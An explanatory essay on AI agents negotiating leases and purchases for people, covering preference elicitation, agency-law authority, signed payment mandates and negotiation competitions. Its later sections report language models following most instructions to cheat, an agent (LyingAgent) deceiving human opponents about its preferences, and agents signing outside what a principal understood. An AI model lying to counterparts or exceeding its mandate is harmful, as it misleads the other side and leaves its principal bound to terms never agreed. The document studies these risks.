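The calculation uses the agent's own probabilities, which is a weakness. If the agent gave the true weights only a 5% chance, it would value the same question at about 0.006 and might not ask it. An overconfident agent will therefore ask too few questions, and this will look considerate.

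Baarslag and Kaisers (2017) gave the general rule in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*. For each question it could ask, the agent finds the best sequence of offers to make after each possible answer and averages their expected utilities. It then subtracts the expected utility of the best sequence it could choose without asking, which gives the expected value of the information. The agent asks the question whose value exceeds its bother cost by the most, and asks nothing if no question's value exceeds its bother cost.

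Their example is an agent that trades household energy for a user, Alice. It can offer a neighbor either some battery capacity now or some energy fifteen minutes later. Alice's utility for the battery deal is known and is below 0.75, while her utility for the later deal could be anything from 0.5 to 1. The agent can ask her whether the later deal is worth more than 0.75. If the battery deal is worth less than 0.625, the question is useless, because the agent would offer the later deal first whatever Alice said. If the battery deal is worth 0.7 and the neighbor has an 80% chance of accepting either offer, asking raises Alice's expected utility by 0.024. That gain shrinks as the neighbor becomes less likely to accept, because Alice's preference matters less when she is unlikely to get the deal she prefers.

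Baarslag and Kaisers tested the rule on three standard negotiation scenarios, about a laptop, a flight booking and a fifty-fifty split. The agent could choose from 258 yes-or-no questions. It did better than agents that chose whichever question would most reduce their uncertainty about the user. It also did significantly better than an agent that asked nothing, as long as each question reduced utility by less than 6% of the maximum. But the user was a program that always answered truthfully, and the agent considered only one question ahead, because planning a whole interview is computationally intractable.

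### Asking before or during the negotiation

Preference elicitation means finding out, by questions or observation, how a principal values different outcomes. An agent can ask its questions before or during bargaining, which *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* calls offline and online elicitation. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) distinguishes value queries, which ask for an outcome's utility as a number, from comparison queries, which ask which of two outcomes is better. Most tenants could say whether they prefer Offer B to Offer A, but hardly any could say that Offer B is worth 0.633 to them.

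Asking during the negotiation has the advantage that some of the offers are real by then. Baarslag and Gerding (2015), in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, worked out when an agent should stop bargaining to consult its user. They used a puzzle that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979, called Pandora's problem. You have several closed boxes with unknown prizes, you pay to open each one, and you can keep only one prize. Weitzman showed that you should give each box an index z, which solves

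E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

where X is the unknown prize, c is the cost of opening the box and E means the expected value. In words, z is the prize you would need to have in hand already for opening the box to be just barely worthwhile. You open the box with the highest index first, and stop when your best prize beats every index that remains.

In Baarslag and Gerding's version, each deal is a box, and asking the user how much they value the deal opens it. Suppose an agent is buying software for Alice near the end of a negotiation. The supplier has proposed a gamble, worth anywhere from 0 to 1 to her, and a safe option, worth 0.4 to 0.6. The agent could also propose a long shot, worth 0.8 to 0.9, which the supplier has a 50% chance of accepting. Ending without a deal is worth 0.2, and each question the agent asks Alice subtracts 0.2 from her payoff.

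The indexes are about 0.37 for the gamble, 0.325 for the long shot and 0.30 for the safe option. The agent should therefore ask about the gamble first, even though its average value is the same as the safe option's, because Alice might value it far above that average. If Alice values the gamble above 0.325, the agent accepts it. Otherwise, the agent asks about the long shot and then proposes it.

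Baarslag and Gerding ran this strategy in 200 simulated scenarios, with ten possible deals in each. It beat the other questioning strategies they tried when the penalty per question was between 0.1 and 0.7. Once the penalty reached about 0.65, the agent did best to ask nothing and walk away. Asking about every deal worked well when the penalty was close to zero and badly otherwise. Entrants faced a similar problem in a 2020 competition described in *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*. Their agents received a partial ranking of outcomes and were penalized for asking further questions.

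In the 2015 model, the agent may propose or accept a deal only after learning how much the user values it, because an unexamined deal might turn out worse than no deal. The 2017 model lets the agent go ahead with deals it is unsure about. It also sets the value of no deal at zero, the bottom of the scale, so the agent can never do worse by signing than by walking away. A real tenant, however, can be worse off with a lease than without one. An agent built on the 2017 model would bother the tenant less, but it could sign a lease that the tenant has never considered and would have refused.

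### Obstacles outside the mathematics

Both models assume that the user can answer the questions and that someone has already listed the issues. *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) explained why agents that negotiate independently were still rare and described three main challenges.

One challenge was giving the agent enough knowledge of the user and the subject. People tire of questions, and an ordinary user can't be expected to build a formal model of an energy contract. A simple model may lead the agent to value offers wrongly, but the user may not understand an accurate one. Baarslag and colleagues raised the possibility of using two models, a detailed one for the agent and a more understandable one for talking to the user. That might be the best available compromise, but the user would then be agreeing to a simplified description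 of the agent's goals while the agent acted on the detailed model.

An agent that negotiates for months may also keep pursuing preferences that its user no longer has. A tenant who wanted a short lease in March might want a longer one by September because she has found a permanent job. As with new questions, the agent should check again when the expected benefit outweighs the effort of asking.

The last was trust. Baarslag and colleagues thought people would hand over control only if they understood the possible consequences. When little is at stake, they suggested simple guarantees on the range of outcomes, like Uber's price bounds for a ride. When more is at stake, they suggested measures of risk. They also wanted users to be able to specify how the agent may behave, not just what it should achieve. They noted that human lawyers may lie for their clients to some extent. A tenant could likewise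 have a view on whether an agent may bluff about a competing apartment, and weights on rent, lease length and fee would not express it.

### What language models learn in five minutes

Language models remove part of the first obstacle, because the tenant can explain what they want in ordinary words and the model can work out which issues are relevant. Researchers are also working on getting models to ask good follow-up questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), for example, draws on decision theory from the 1970s and recent work with language models. Open questions can bring out wishes that no form would have covered. When Claude asked one participant in Anthropic's Project Deal for negotiating tips, the participant wanted it to haggle like an exasperated cowboy.

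Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, tested how well an agent can represent someone after a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they like to read. Each then sent a Claude-powered agent onto an open trading floor, where it pitched, haggled and struck deals with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to take home a summer book they would enjoy.

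The participants also ranked ten books by interest, which let Anthropic check the agents' rankings against theirs. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs of books. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

That may be right, but guessing at random would get 50%. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the average agent ordered about 27 of them correctly, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. The 61% figure also counts all mistakes equally, although swapping someone's fifth and sixth choices is mostly harmless, while swapping their first and second could leave them with the wrong book.

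The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. As in the lease problem, an agent with the wrong weights can bargain flawlessly and still end up with Offer A.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, which suggests that careful instructions may not make up for a weaker model. But a better model can't solve the information problem by itself, because it has no information about preferences that the person neither stated nor implied.

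Five minutes of questions may be about right for trading a book. Baarslag and Kaisers's rule measures the bother of answering as a share of what is at stake, so a minute of annoyance counts for far less in a deal over a year's rent. A leasing agent should usually ask more questions than a book-trading agent, even if people find the questions just as tedious.

### Preferences that form during bargaining

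A longer interview might not help if the preferences don't exist yet. People often find out what they want by bargaining. A tenant who has never thought about exit fees may start to care about them when the landlord insists on one. They may first consider how likely they are to move when they see that avoiding the fee costs $140 a month. If the agent asks a week earlier how much each term matters to them, the tenant will probably make something up.

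Baarslag and colleagues acknowledge that much of their field assumes people have preferences that an agent can accurately elicit, and that psychology complicates this assumption. People can reverse their preference between two outcomes depending on whether they see them as gains or losses. In a negotiation, they often judge their own result against what the other side seems to be getting, even though this doesn't change what they receive. Whether they accept a deal also depends on how they feel about themselves, the process and the relationship, for example whether they lost face or the other side listened to them. A tenant who sends an agent misses most of these experiences, and so may never form the preferences they would have formed by bargaining in person.

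The objection is strongest against an agent that interviews the tenant once and then signs. An agent that asks during the negotiation can show the tenant Offers A and B and let them form a preference between real leases, but it also chooses how to word the question. "Pay $140 a month more to avoid a fee" and "keep your freedom to leave for $140 a month" describe the same choice, but some tenants will answer them differently. Human brokers can also influence clients through wording, but they can't test different wordings on thousands of clients as an agent could.

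The objection also applies to some preferences more than others. The tenant may have no view on exit fees but know that their job might end in the spring. Offer B costs at most $1,680 more over the year, whereas leaving early under Offer A costs $5,700. On money alone, a tenant with more than about a 30% chance of leaving early should take Offer B. An interviewer can ask about that chance before any landlord has made an offer, and most people will find this easier to answer than a question about weights because it concerns their own lives.

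Some preferences will still be unformed when the negotiation starts. The tenant can leave those to the agent's judgment, but has to do so knowingly. An agent that infers from a chat about rent that the fee hardly matters is predicting a choice the tenant has not made.

The agent can easily fix this by telling the tenant what its guess implies. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it would say, "I'll accept a three-month fee for leaving early if it saves you more than $50 a month. Is that all right?" A tenant who might have to move in the spring will say no, and one who agrees will at least understand the trade.

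## Setting the limits of the agent's authority

An agent can know exactly what the tenant wants and still lack permission to sign a lease that provides it. The agent uses the tenant's preferences to choose among the leases its mandate allows it to sign. Lawyers have long had to decide how far such permission extends, and their answers are useful even though an AI is not legally an agent.

### What the agent can reasonably believe

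Under section 2.01 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority to bind its principal if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants it to act that way. Section 2.02 extends this authority to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency*, someone driving a package across the country for a principal may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, but not a gaming system.

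If the agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, that meaning determines its authority. Otherwise, the agent must read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, considering the context and its duty of loyalty. The same words can therefore give different amounts of authority. "Sign anything under $2,000" literally covers a two-year lease with a three-month exit fee, but if the tenant has told the agent that their job might end in the spring, the agent could hardly believe the tenant wants that lease.

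Another of the casebook's problems involves a photographer, Pat, who lets a business manager, Anne, endorse and deposit checks. A magazine sends a check with a line on the back stating that whoever endorses it releases all claims. The question is whether Anne has actual authority to release Pat's claims. She probably doesn't, because she believes Pat wants her only to endorse and deposit checks. A tenant can become bound to an exit fee in much the same way, because the fee is attached to an act they did permit. However, the tenant's agent has a better argument for having authority than Anne does, because people who ask for a lease generally expect some terms they haven't discussed.

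The agent has to judge all this when it acts, not when it receives its instructions. Under section 3.09, authority ends once the agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. If the tenant approves a one-year lease on Tuesday and forwards an email about a job in another city on Thursday, the agent should check with the tenant before signing on Friday.

Actual authority is closer to meaningful authorization than the rules on attribution are, but it still depends on what the agent could reasonably understand rather than on what the principal understood. The tenant who left the exit fee at the pre-filled "0 to 3 months" gave the agent actual authority to accept a three-month fee, even if they never noticed the setting.

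### General and special mandates

Lawyers in continental Europe look first at the powers the principal granted. As Rida explains, a representative who goes beyond those powers generally doesn't bind the principal, unless the representative appeared to have authority. The French Civil Code distinguishes a special mandate, which covers one or more particular matters, from a general mandate, which covers all the principal's affairs. Under article 1988, a mandate in general terms permits only acts of administration, such as arranging repairs. The representative needs an express mandate to sell, mortgage or otherwise dispose of property.

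A third problem from the casebook illustrates the difference. A family authorizes one member to settle a lawsuit with a man who cuts timber on their land. To decide whether she can give him the land as part of the settlement, an American lawyer would have to work out what she could reasonably infer from the circumstances. A French lawyer could say no almost immediately, because nobody expressly gave her the power to dispose of the land.

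The French approach seems to suit AI agents, which are good at finding reasons why an instruction might cover what they are about to do. Some decisions are serious enough that a generally worded authorization should never cover them, however plausible the inference. But the French categories wouldn't help the tenant much, because a court would probably treat an ordinary apartment lease as administration, although it may be the tenant's largest commitment of the year. A better list for consumer agents would include commitments that last a long time, cost a large share of the person's income or are expensive to leave.

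Some laws also require the principal to grant authority in a particular form. Under section 3.02 of the Restatement, a principal is usually not bound without a signed record of the agent's authority where the law requires one. California requires written authority for an agent who signs a lease of more than a year. In England, a person must grant a power of attorney by deed, in front of a witness, but German law generally lets people grant authority informally even if the contract itself needs a special form. It is unclear how much these rules would protect someone using an AI. If the software is only a tool, there is no agent whose authority needs documenting, and a tenant's own electronic signature may be enough.

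### Writing the mandate

A tenant writing a special mandate has several choices to make.

| Choice | Possible instruction for the lease |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | Negotiate and sign one lease for an apartment downtown |
| Price limit | Never agree to more than $2,050 a month, including mandatory charges |
| Reserved decisions | Ask me before agreeing to anything I haven't mentioned that costs money or is hard to undo |
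| Disclosures | You may give my income and move-in date, but not the most I would pay |
| Tactics | You may start low and decline to answer, but don't say anything false |
| Other agents | Don't let another agent sign for me |
| Expiry | Stop once I have a lease, or on June 30 |

People can easily forget to limit an agent to one agreement. An agent negotiating with five landlords at once could then accept two leases, each of which meets every other limit.

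The instruction about unmentioned terms matters because no list of terms is complete. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the American law firm Goodwin, gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight matching everything the user specified, but with one hour for the passenger to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition, and would have a good case under the Restatement's test, but it is better to avoid the dispute. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) mentions a policy under which the agent needs human approval to use any resource that the user has neither explicitly approved nor explicitly forbidden. A lease has dozens of clauses, so applying this policy literally would produce far too many questions. The tenant's instruction therefore covers only unmentioned terms that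 are costly or hard to undo.

An agent may also pass work to other agents. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, it can appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so, and it remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Since an AI can't pay for a subagent's mistakes, the limits on the authority it passes on matter more. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes that permissions must narrow each time one agent delegates to another. If the leasing agent uses a second agent to compile references, the second agent may need the tenant's employment history but shouldn't be able to sign anything. South and colleagues suggest that the second agent restate its permissions in a structured form, which the user or the first agent then approves and logs.

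A principal can almost always revoke an agent's authority, even after promising not to. Under section 3.10, the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Notifying a software agent could take less than a second, but the agent may still have apparent authority if the landlord doesn't know about the revocation. The tenant's bank may not know either. According to Goodwin, a user who gives payment credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the payments that follow unless the user notified the bank of a revocation or the bank breached its own security procedures. A tenant who only switches the agent off in the app may therefore still be bound by its agreements and responsible for its payments.

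### Accept, ask or refuse

A single price limit divides leases into those the agent may accept and those it must refuse. A second limit creates an ask-first band between them, a range of terms the agent may accept only after the principal approves. The tenant could let the agent accept any rent up to $1,950 without asking, require approval for rents above that, up to $2,050, and forbid anything higher.

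If the mandate covers only rent, the agent signs Offer A because its rent is $1,900, and the tenant finds out about the three-month fee afterwards. Offer B suits the tenant better, but the agent would have needed their approval to sign it because its rent is $2,040.

The tenant can fix this by adding "ask if the fee exceeds one month". With a limit on length as well, the mandate would be:

| | Accept alone | Ask first | Never accept |
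| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly rent | Up to $1,950 | Above $1,950, up to $2,050 | Above $2,050 |
| Fee for leaving early | Up to 1 month's rent | Above 1 month's rent | No fixed limit |
| Lease length | Up to 12 months | None | Above 12 months |

The agent refuses a lease if any term is in the last column, accepts it without asking if every term is in the first, and otherwise asks the tenant. It now asks the tenant about Offer A because of its fee and Offer B because of its rent. If both offers are still open, the tenant can compare them.

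The tenant can check how much a mandate permits by looking at the worst lease the agent may sign alone and deciding whether they would mind if the agent signed it. As long as the tenant always prefers a lower rent, a shorter lease and a smaller fee, the worst lease is the one with every term at its limit. Under the rent-only mandate, that lease costs $1,950 a month for two years, with a three-month fee. With the tenant's true weights, its utility is 0.313, far below Offer A's 0.508. Under the fuller mandate, the worst lease costs $1,950 a month for one year, with a one-month fee. Its utility is 0.646, slightly above Offer B's 0.633. The tenant doesn't need to calculate these utilities to use the test.

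An app could instead set the thresholds on a lease's total utility. Suppose the agent signs alone at 0.6 or above, asks between 0.45 and 0.6, and refuses anything lower. With the tenant's true weights, it would sign Offer B and ask about Offer A, which seems right. But with the mistaken weights from the short interview, Offer A scores 0.667 and Offer B scores 0.487, so the agent would ask about Offer B and sign Offer A without giving the tenant a chance to correct the mistake. Limits on individual terms are cruder, and the agent will sometimes interrupt the tenant over a good lease, but these limits still work when the agent has the weights wrong.

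A landlord can also exploit limits on individual terms. If the landlord knows that the agent can accept $1,950 without asking the tenant, they have a reason to offer exactly $1,950 and recover the rest through a parking charge or a "move-in fee". This is why the mandate's price limit includes mandatory charges. It is also a reason to keep the $1,950 threshold as private as the maximum rent. A tenant choosing one apartment can set the threshold low and answer a few extra questions from the agent, but this is harder for a firm that signs hundreds of contracts a week.

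### Limits that a computer can check

If the tenant's limits exist only in a chat with the agent, they depend on the agent following them, and language models don't always do so. Engineers have therefore been designing ways to check limits with ordinary software outside the model.

South and colleagues propose building on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let people sign in to websites and give one service access to another. The user would issue a digitally signed delegation token that identifies the user and the agent, states what the agent may do, and includes conditions such as an expiry time. Before dealing with the agent, a service could use the token to check that the agent is an AI, whom it represents, and whether it has permission for the action.

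South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous to enforce by themselves. They propose that a language model translate the instructions into formal rules for the user to review. If the tenant wrote "no big exit fees", for example, the model would have to define "big", perhaps as more than one month's rent, and the tenant could see and correct that definition. They acknowledge that users may miss subtle translation errors, especially in long policies. Formal rules also work better for controlling access to resources, such as files and websites, than for open-ended tasks. A rule that stops an agent from opening a folder is much easier to write than one that defines a reasonable compromise about repairs.

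Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies signed limits to shopping. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and a payment mandate covers how it pays. If the user is present, they see the final purchase and approve it directly. If the user is absent, they sign "open" mandates in advance that list conditions, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a specific purchase. The merchant and the payment companies then use conventional code to check that the purchase meets the conditions. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that will let the agent finish its task. It also forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives notice that the previous attempt failed, which would stop a leasing agent from taking two apartments.

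AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the standard conditions, which include permitted merchants and items, a price range, a total budget and payment dates. None covers exit fees or similar contract terms, though developers can define new conditions. A tenant who used only the standard conditions could limit the rent but not the exit fee, so the mandate would still allow Offer A.

AP2 has something like an ask-first band. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the user's request can require the user to come back and confirm. But the merchant decides when to ask, and a landlord who is happy with a three-month fee has little reason to interrupt the sale.

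AP2 is more helpful in keeping the customer's spending limits secret from the merchant. The limits are in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, while the merchant receives the checkout mandate. However, AP2 allows a merchant to process its own payments. Such a merchant might learn after a sale how much more the customer was willing to pay, and could use that information in later sales.

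The card networks have also introduced rules. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released its framework for AI purchases on April 18, 2026. According to Goodwin's summary, a company offering AI payments must register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. Complying may protect the company from Visa's fines, but a customer can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

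The older payment categories don't fit agent purchases well. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* points out that no network rule has a dedicated class for a purchase that an agent makes days or weeks after the user's instruction. If the network treats the purchase as customer-initiated, it expects a human to take part at that moment. If it treats the purchase as merchant-initiated, it expects an earlier transaction between the customer and the merchant, which may not exist if the agent chose the merchant.

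Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, developed with Google, describes a tamper-resistant record of what a customer authorized. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, the record combines the customer's identity, their instructions and the resulting transaction. The Alliance also says the customer must complete a biometric step before the agent can buy anything.

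### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a mandate is good evidence that someone with the tenant's credentials approved the text and that it hasn't changed since. If the tenant later denies having allowed a rent of $1,950, the record will settle the matter. The signature also protects the tenant, because an agent can't raise its own limit without being detected.

A signature does not prove that the agent stayed within its mandate. In *Provable Authority*, a paper from a company that sells authorization technology, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) note that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its delegated purpose or after its principal's authority has changed. Software can catch such cases if someone has written the relevant limit as a rule.

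Software can't check as easily whether the tenant understood the limit. AP2 requires the user to approve mandates on a "Trusted Surface", meaning a screen that the other parties trust to obtain informed consent. The protocol's verification steps cover signatures, matching records and conditions, but not what the user understood. The shopping agent also drafts the mandate that sets its own authority, based on its interpretation of what the user wants. If that interpretation is wrong and the tenant signs without noticing, the error becomes a valid limit.

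The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in 1941 that legal formalities provide evidence and also make people pause before they commit themselves. A fingerprint scan is excellent evidence, but it takes about a second, which leaves little time to pause. Although a witnessed deed is worse evidence in some ways, having to find a witness will probably make a person think about what they are signing.

AP2 has a safeguard that could help, which requires the agent to state its understanding of a purchase and get the user's approval before buying on its own. For the rent-only mandate, "I'll find you a downtown apartment for up to $1,950" would be accurate but nearly useless. The agent could instead describe the worst lease the mandate permits: "I may sign for two years at $1,950 a month, and leaving early would cost you three months' rent." A tenant who approves that description has almost certainly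 understood the limit, though most tenants would change the limit instead.

### Lies told for a vague goal

If a tenant tells an agent "Get me the lowest rent you can" and says nothing about lying, the agent might try to lower the rent by inventing a cheaper offer from another landlord. It is hard to say whether the tenant authorized the lie, partly because some people give vague instructions to avoid asking for dishonesty outright.

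Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found evidence of this. In their first experiment, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others gave instructions to a simple program. When people had to specify what the program should report for each roll, about 75% were honest. When they chose example reports to train it on, about half were. When they set a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% chose complete accuracy. The results were very similar in a second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate.

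The 15% figure probably exaggerates how many people wanted to cheat. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. A person who picked the middle may not have thought of it as asking for false reports. But Köbis and colleagues got the same main results when they used the size of the reported rolls instead of these categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial. Confusion about the dial would be nearly as bad for authorization as dishonesty, since either way the program was misreporting rolls for people who had never told it to.

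In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. The writers classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some dishonesty, and they didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans. Three of the four language models tested followed 98% of the instructions that asked for full cheating, and the fourth followed 79%. Across this task and a similar one about evading a tax that went to the Red Cross, human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of such instructions, although they lost money by refusing.

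The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. These are all old, so current agents may well behave differently. The finding about dials is more likely to last because it concerns people, and the first two experiments didn't use language models at all. A leasing app with a slider from "be fair" to "save me money" would give users a very similar way to ask for dishonesty without mentioning it.

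Under the Restatement's test, a vague goal by itself doesn't give an agent actual authority to lie. The agent would need to reasonably believe that the tenant wanted it to lie, and people can bargain for a low rent without inventing offers. But some tenants do want the agent to lie. An agent might correctly infer from a tenant's earlier messages that they would be delighted with a made-up competing offer. That tenant has some responsibility for the lie, and having been vague shouldn't excuse them. Another tenant could move the slider to the same place and be horrified by what the agent did, so the agent can't tell from the setting alone whether a tenant would want it to lie.

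If the user's instructions don't mention lying, the agent should therefore assume it isn't allowed to lie. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. They also found that the most effective way to stop the models from cheating was to end the user's message with an explicit, task-specific prohibition. General reminders about honesty were much less effective for three of the four models. A leasing app could add "do not invent other offers or misstate the tenant's circumstances" to every mandate so that tenants wouldn't have to remember to ask for it.

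The tenant has no right to deceive the landlord and so can't give that right to an agent, even if a setting lets them explicitly choose to permit lies. But they can let the agent keep their maximum rent private, open with a low offer and walk away from a bad deal.

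## What negotiation competitions and trials show about AI negotiators

A mandate limits how badly an agent can do, but a skilled agent and a clumsy one can get very different leases within the same limits, so the tenant has good reason to ask how well an agent bargains before letting it sign anything. Most of the evidence on bargaining skill comes from competitions in which the agents receive their preferences in advance.

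### How the longest-running competition works

Researchers have held the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) every year since 2010. Teams submit programs that negotiate against each other in round-robin tournaments. The first edition had 7 participants, and more than 850 people have taken part since (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026, *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*).

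The rules of the main league are in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026*. One agent makes an opening offer. The other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away, and they take turns until they agree or reach a deadline, which is a fixed number of rounds that both know in advance. Each agent receives its own utility function and reservation value, but not its opponent's. Its score for the deal is its advantage:

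advantage = (u(o) − r) / (max u − r)

Here u(o) is the utility of the agreed outcome, r is the utility of no deal, and max u is the utility of the best possible outcome. With the tenant's true weights, Offer A is worth 0.508, Offer B is worth 0.633, and the best possible lease is worth 1. If having no lease is worth 0.45, an agent scores 0.11 for signing Offer A, 0.33 for signing Offer B, and zero for walking away.

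The organizers of this league give the tenant's agent the tenant's correct weights, so it would never sign Offer A as a result of guessing them wrongly. It only has to guess what the opponent wants. In 2026 the two agents also divided an extra point according to whose guess was better, so an agent gained by misleading its opponent. The organizers scored a guess by how well it ranked the possible outcomes, which, leaving ties aside, means the share of pairs it put in the right order. If the tenant's agent gets 80% of pairs right about the landlord, and the landlord's agent gets 40% right about the tenant, the tenant's agent receives two-thirds of the point.

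The rules illustrate deception with an example of two people dividing fruit. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best. Anna pretends to want the bananas too, then "gives them up" in return for the apples and cherries. A tenant's agent could similarly pretend to want a long lease and "concede" a short one. It could do this through its offers alone, so a mandate that only forbids false statements might not prevent it. Some tenants would consider this ordinary haggling, but others would not want it done for them and would have mixed feelings about an agent that scored well in the 2026 league.

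### Recent winners

In the 2025 main league, one agent negotiated with several opponents in turn. In a job-hunt scenario, it kept only the best deal. It had to decide how good an offer should be before it stopped looking. Two agents tied for first place with a score of 0.399. RUFL, from Rutgers University, estimated the chances of various later deals, but limited how far ahead it looked because the number of combinations grows exponentially. SAC Agent, from the University of Tehran, used machine learning to decide how fast to concede and assumed that no further deals would follow.

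The rankings weren't very stable between rounds. In ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025), UfunATAgent ranked eleventh of the twelve finalists in the qualifying round but third in the final. ProbaBot qualified second but finished outside the top three. Someone choosing an agent by its rank should therefore consider how similar the test was to their own negotiation.

ANAC also has a supply-chain league, where agents buy materials and sell products for simulated factories. In 2025, for the second year in a row, the winners relied on rules of thumb suited to the market rather than complex models of their opponents. The winner of the harder track, for example, based its minimum prices on expected manufacturing and storage costs.

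The 2026 competition ended in Bremen in August. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) lists ChangAgent first and the organizers' default agent last on the main league's season leaderboard, after a tournament of 25,600 negotiations. This leaderboard is separate from the final standings.

### Agents that know only part of what their user wants

The 2019 and 2020 editions came closer to the tenant's problem. In 2019 the organizers gave each agent a ranking of a limited number of possible agreements, but scored the agent with a complete utility function it never saw. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2020) report in *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* that the winner, AgentGG, averaged a utility of 0.76, while the weakest of the 21 agents averaged 0.32. The organizers concluded that an agent can reconstruct enough of a user's preferences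 from a partial ranking to negotiate well.

*AhBuNe Agent* (Yildirim, Sunman and Aydoğan, 2023) describes the winner in 2020, when agents could also ask questions by giving up some utility. The agent never gave up more than 0.05 of utility on questions, which for the tenant is equivalent to $40 a month in rent. In a negotiation with more than 100 possible outcomes, it tried to start with at least ten of them ranked, which for the lease would mean ten out of more than 3,000.

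AhBuNe estimated which issues mattered most from such a ranking. For each issue, it calculated the average position of the outcomes with each possible term. If leases without an exit fee were mostly near the top and leases with a three-month fee mostly near the bottom, it would infer that the fee was important to the tenant, but if the averages were close together, that the tenant hardly cared. With only ten leases, this inference can be wrong, because the ones without a fee might also happen to have the lowest rents. In the last 2% of the negotiation, AhBuNe asked about the offers on which its opponent seemed to have conceded most.

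These results show that limited information can be enough if it is correct. The simulated users ranked every outcome correctly, but a tenant ranking ten leases on a phone might put two in the wrong order.

### Agents that negotiate with people

In 2017, ANAC added a league in which agents negotiate against people. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) describes the first edition, in which each agent faced 25 people recruited online and competed for separate prizes for points and likeability. LyingAgent won the most points. It persuaded people that it wanted the same items they did, then conceded items that were nearly worthless to it. Mell and colleagues thought this tactic and the agent's friendly manner let it appear fair while it took more than its opponent.

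Two of the most successful agents in 2019 controlled how people communicated with them. One told people to answer its questions by pressing emoji buttons, and the other made them describe their preferences in a set order. People mostly complied, and the organizers decided to set the interface in advance the next year. A tenant who personally negotiates with a landlord's AI might likewise give away information just by answering its questions in the order they appear.

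In a pilot at a 2025 conference, 27 people negotiated about 1,450 times against AI agents. ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025) gives agreement rates of 40% to 49%, depending on the scenario. Anyone who played a scenario more than four times kept only their best three scores, so they could make extreme demands and lose nothing if the agent refused. The low rates therefore don't show that the agents were bad at reaching agreement. The winners, who played 177 and 203 times, had also designed winning agents that year, so they weren't typical members of the public.

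The full league returned in 2026, with messages in ordinary language alongside the offers. According to ANAC's *Call for Submissions*, the organizers planned to judge agents on the utility they achieved and on how their human opponents perceived them. Opponents can report what it is like to negotiate against an agent, but not what it is like to be represented by one. A new league for 2027 will come closer to testing representation. ANAC (2026) describes it as one in which an agent and a person team up against a third party and are scored on their joint result.

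### Warm and dominant agents

Entrants in most ANAC leagues write negotiating programs, but in the competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), they wrote instructions for a language model. The 253 entrants included negotiation experts as well as computer scientists. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came mainly from their instructions. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, an apartment lease and a job offer. The first version of the paper covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the version published in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan, where much of the team works.

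The researchers judged each agent by how much value it claimed for itself, how much value the two sides created together, how good an impression it left on its counterpart, and how few turns it needed. They also had another model rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and competitiveness).

Warm agents reached deals more often. In the lease and job negotiations, where the sides could gain by trading one issue against another, they also earned more points on average. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents earned more points when they reached a deal, but created less total value for the two sides.

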